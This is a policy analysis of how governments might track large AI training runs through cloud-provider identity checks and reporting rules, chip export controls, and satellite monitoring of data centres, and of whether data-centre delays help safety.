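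It is harder for a provider to tell whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions, which is called inference. But training usually keeps a fixed block of chips busy for weeks while they exchange data, whereas inference rises and falls with demand, so a provider can often tell them apart without reading its customer's files. A customer could disguise the pattern, but doing so would waste expensive compute.

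### What the Commerce Department proposed

The US Commerce Department tried to make record keeping and identity checks compulsory. An executive order of January 2021 directed it to require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, and another in October 2023 added a reporting requirement for large training runs. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, published a draft rule in January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The emergency in the title concerns foreign hackers who rent American servers, launch attacks from them and move to new ones before investigators can obtain records.

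The rule would have applied to any American company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. It would have covered free trials and resellers, but not the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks, and American providers would have had 30 days to stop working with any reseller that did not.

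The Commerce Department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure covers a core group of cloud providers. The higher one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't resell cloud services. The estimated cost ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year.

| Duty | Who it concerns | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
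| Collect | All customers | Record name, address, means of payment, email, telephone and internet addresses |
| Verify | Foreign customers, and foreigners who control a customer or own at least 25% of it | Form a reasonable belief about who they really are |
| Keep | Records of those checks | Store them for two years after the account closes or was last used |
| Report | Foreign customers training a large model that could help hackers | Tell Commerce within 15 days |
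| Certify | The provider's own procedures | Update them and confirm this to Commerce every year |

A training report would have given the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the model of chip. It would also have described how the customer protected its trained models and listed any thefts in the previous four years. A provider with a good programme against abuse could get an exemption from the identity checks, but not from these reports.

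Commerce never set the size of training run that providers would have to report. It planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as technology changed. The 2023 executive order had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's.

The draft's worked examples show who must report, and when, in some awkward cases. If an American company invests in a foreign lab partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe the lab will spend them on a large training run, the company must report. If a run starts out too small to count and later grows, the duty to report begins when the provider learns of the change. If one company does the training on computers in another company's building, the company doing the training must report, rather than the building's owner.

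The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have helped officials find out about foreign labs that rent from American clouds. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so their training runs would not have produced reports under the rule. The 2023 order required American developers to report to the government directly, so the proposal would have added almost nothing to what officials knew about these two labs, which rent the most.

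### The objections

In 2021 the Commerce Department consulted on the identity checks and received 21 comments. Most commenters mentioned the cost, and some predicted that skilled hackers would get round the checks. The draft also let the department restrict accounts for a named foreigner or a whole country, and critics thought this power would drive customers to foreign providers.

In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the aim of the 2024 draft but expected the checks to be ineffective. It found little public evidence of the threat and warned that the rule would look like American interference with foreign users. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies asked for clearer exemptions and for providers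 to be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models.

The objection that customers could evade identity checks is strong for hackers but weak for large training runs. A hacker who needs two servers for an afternoon can use a stolen card and a new email address, but a customer who needs 10,000 chips for a month signs a contract, pays a deposit and talks to engineers, so the provider already knows a good deal about them. The objection about cost is also weaker for large training runs. Commerce assumed each identity check would take 20 minutes, which adds up over thousands of small accounts, but very few customers train models of the size it had in mind. The AI part of the proposal would probably have met less resistance on its own.

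Relying on customers' statements would have saved work but removed most of the rule's value. Under the draft, a provider "knows" about a training run if it is aware that one is highly probable and avoids finding out. If a customer's bill shows 7 million chip-hours on one connected cluster, a signed statement that no large training run is taking place would be hard to believe.

### What became of it

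President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left in place the 2021 order on identity checks, which he had issued himself. In March 2026 he extended the national emergency behind that order for another year, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). Commerce could still finish the identity-check half of the rule, but it does not appear to have done so. The legal database AGORA lists the proposal as not yet enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, though that entry comes from a March 2025 copy.

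The government turned to export controls instead. A January 2026 rule on selling certain advanced chips to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyers to screen their customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. In March, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

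In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a narrower rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 2009 Commerce had held that renting out computing capacity was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. The bureau wanted to stop this, according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

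Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will supply significant compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

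"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a total of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, a customer with that many chips would need more than a year to reach 10^25 operations. The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, so a company could rent just under 760 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites, about 15,000 in all, but it would struggle to train one large model on them.

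Export controls apply to chips that leave the United States, so the November rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify that customer.

European law instead puts the duty on developers, and their cloud providers do not have to report training runs. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

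| Rule | Who must act | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US customer-identification proposal | American cloud providers | None for identity checks; never set for training runs | Not in force |
| US remote-access rule | Chip exporters and overseas data centres | About 760 H100s for companies from listed countries | In force since November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Developers | 10^25 operations | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
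| California's frontier AI law | Developers | 10^26 operations | Took effect in January 2026 |

Fixed thresholds cover more models as compute grows. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running all of them at 40% of peak speed, it could have performed 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, in about six hours. Renting enough compute for this would have cost about $9 million at the August 2025 price for GB200 chips, and would cost about $32 million at the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX. Many companies can afford that, so by late 2026 the EU threshold no longer singled out the largest labs. California's threshold is ten times higher and singles them out better, but it will have the same problem in a few years.

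### Many suppliers, few owners

Sastry and colleagues' examples of a concentrated supply chain are chip design, chip factories and the machines those factories use. Cloud computing is less concentrated, and the shortage of compute has led the labs to use more providers. OpenAI now has agreements with at least six, and Anthropic's suppliers include start-ups such as Lambda and Nscale.

The paperwork would cost these companies little. Commerce's highest estimate is about $93,000 a year per company, a tiny sum for a provider with a $35 billion contract. Security is a bigger worry, because a young company still looking for a loan has to protect some of the world's most valuable models as well as Google does.

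Using more providers also means each one sees less of a lab's computing. Suppose a lab performs 1.2 × 10^26 operations for one model, divided equally between four providers. Each supplies 3 × 10^25, well below a threshold of 10^26, so none has to report unless it knows about the others. A developer's report covers the whole run but depends on the developer's honesty. A regulator that received reports from both the providers and the developer could compare the providers' total with the developer's figure.

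Some compute may have no cloud provider to report it. Anthropic, for example, leases chips from a special purpose vehicle. Commerce's definition covers services in which the customer typically does not control most of the hardware. If Anthropic runs the leased chips itself, neither the vehicle nor the landlord fits that definition well. Labs that buy or lease their own chips can fall outside a rule for cloud providers without trying to avoid it.

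Five companies still owned about 71% of the chips at the end of 2025, and Broadcom and Google support most of the lending for Anthropic's leased chips and buildings. These companies could refuse to supply or guarantee a customer that broke the rules. But a guarantor knows only whether the rent is paid, not how the chips are used, and a chip designer may not know who rents its products after delivery. Regulators therefore have to get their information from one part of the supply chain and use their strongest powers on another. The November rule is meant to connect the two by requiring exporters to check who the data centre's customers are.

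### Providers that own part of their customers

Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic. If cloud providers had to report on American labs, these companies would be reporting on businesses whose success makes them money.

The maximum civil fine in the 2024 proposal was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. If a provider has a $1 billion contract with a 40% profit margin and believes an honest report would lose it the contract, staying silent would protect $400 million in profit but risk a fine of up to $2 billion. On a rough calculation, reporting is more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. If the report would also take $500 million off the value of the provider's shares in the lab, the chance of discovery has to be above 45%.

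This exaggerates the temptation, because a provider would rarely lose a customer by filing a routine report, especially if every competitor had to file the same one. Banks report on customers who pay them fees, and executives who wilfully broke Commerce's rule would have risked up to 20 years in prison. Providers have more reason to avoid cutting off a customer than to avoid reporting one. Anthropic probably supplied about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI supplied about 11% of Microsoft's. Neither provider would suspend such a customer on its own initiative over a doubtful case. Regulators can reasonably rely on investors to keep records, but should themselves decide when to enforce the rules.

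Most of these providers also compete with the labs, which creates the opposite risk. SpaceX, for example, could gain from an exaggerated report about Anthropic. Requiring providers to verify what their customers are doing would also give them an official reason to look more closely at a competitor's work, and US competition officials have already raised concerns about what cloud partners can see. Heim and colleagues' methods reduce this problem because they use only chip counts, hours and patterns of use, which the provider already has.

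### Watching buildings from above

A regulator can check some of this without asking anyone. Large data centres need rows of chillers or cooling towers to remove heat, and satellites can photograph most of them. Researchers measure this equipment, estimate how much heat it can remove, and use that to work out the site's power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) combined such images with permits for 13 American sites and forecast opening dates as late as January 2028, more than two years ahead.

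By September 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, up from about 15% at the start. The number of sites grew more than sixfold while their share of compute about tripled, because the biggest sites came first, and the remaining 56% will be harder to find.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists prices for satellite images from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. If each of the 86 sites covered five square kilometres, monthly images at $300 per square kilometre would cost about $1.5 million a year, much less than one megawatt of AI servers.

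FAS studied sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates and found that company announcements did not always match what was visible there. It recommends satellite images as one of several ways to check compliance with a future international agreement on AI. Heim and Pilz were more doubtful in 2024, because an image does not show the type or number of chips or how much power they are using. This is a serious limitation, because newer chips can provide much more compute from the same power without changing how the building looks from above. Images also can't show who is renting the chips or what they are training.

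FAS focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may be inside ordinary buildings. The old factories that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering in September 2026 are below that size, so the shortage was pushing some compute into the buildings that satellites are least likely to identify.

Construction also gives officials a chance to set conditions, because a developer waiting for a permit or a grid connection will agree to a lot to get it sooner. IFP, a Washington think tank that considers grid connections a key constraint on AI data centres, has proposed speeding up developers' projects in return for security. A federal offer like this seems more promising than using the permits that have held up projects so far. New Mexico's environment officials can refuse Oracle's campus over air pollution, but a court would probably reject a condition about AI training in an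 air permit.

Developers can respond to delays by building abroad. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files reports. An American cloud provider could therefore move a project from Texas to Brazil without a chip licence. If it used a foreign subsidiary, the identity checks proposed in 2024 would not have applied there either. But a new site takes about two years, so a developer that is seven months behind at home will usually stay. Delays are more likely to influence where it builds its next campus.

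American officials also worry that delays help China. In Epoch AI's November 2026 comparison, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since 2024. At that rate, Horinger is about 27 months behind. A six-month standstill in the United States would cut the gap to about 21 months if Chinese sites kept growing.

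Comparing two sites is a crude way to compare two countries, since a lab can use several data centres and Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. Unlike America, China is mainly short of chips. It has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Late data centres in Texas won't relieve that shortage unless the idle chips go to Chinese customers.

### Do late buildings buy time for safety?

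The case for welcoming delays is that they give safety researchers longer to study today's models before more capable ones replace them. They also give governments longer to write rules, without having to persuade anyone to slow down. If a lab's whole building programme slips by six months, its models may arrive roughly two to six months late, depending on how much better methods make up for the missing chips.

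But safety research also needs compute, and a lab that is short of it tends to put its customers and its next model ahead of experiments. For example, a safety team that runs 100 experiments a year would finish 50 before a model due in six months. If a shortage delayed the model by another six months but took away 60% of the team's compute, the team would finish only 40 in the full year. The delay helps safety research only if the lab protects the team's share of compute, or if the research is short of people rather than chips.

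When a data centre is late, the scarce chips meant for it may go to another lab. A delay at OpenAI would then slow its work and speed up a competitor, which may be more or less careful than OpenAI.

A more worrying possibility is that late capacity arrives all at once. If a lab planned to quadruple its compute every year and nothing opened for six months, its compute would double on the day the backlog opened. If its compute had grown gradually over those six months, the lab could have tested models of increasing size and had more warning of any new dangers.

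The likelihood of a sudden jump in compute depends on the cause of the delay. When buildings lack electricity, as in New Mexico, construction can continue and chips can pile up, so a permit or a pipeline could bring a lot of compute online at once. When electricians or transformers are scarce, the buildings are unfinished and capacity arrives later and gradually. A single site can't cause a large jump in either case. All 1.5 gigawatts at the New Mexico campus would add about a tenth to the capacity OpenAI could have at the end of 2028. Capacity could double only if the same thing were holding up many sites.

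Governments have also been slow to use the time they had. After the 2021 executive order, Commerce took three years to propose its customer checks, and nearly three more years have passed without a final rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licences, and then took 18 months to issue a replacement. At the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's AI compute grew about sixfold in those 18 months. A six-month construction delay is useful to a regulator that already has a drafted rule and staff to enforce it, but far too short for one starting from nothing.
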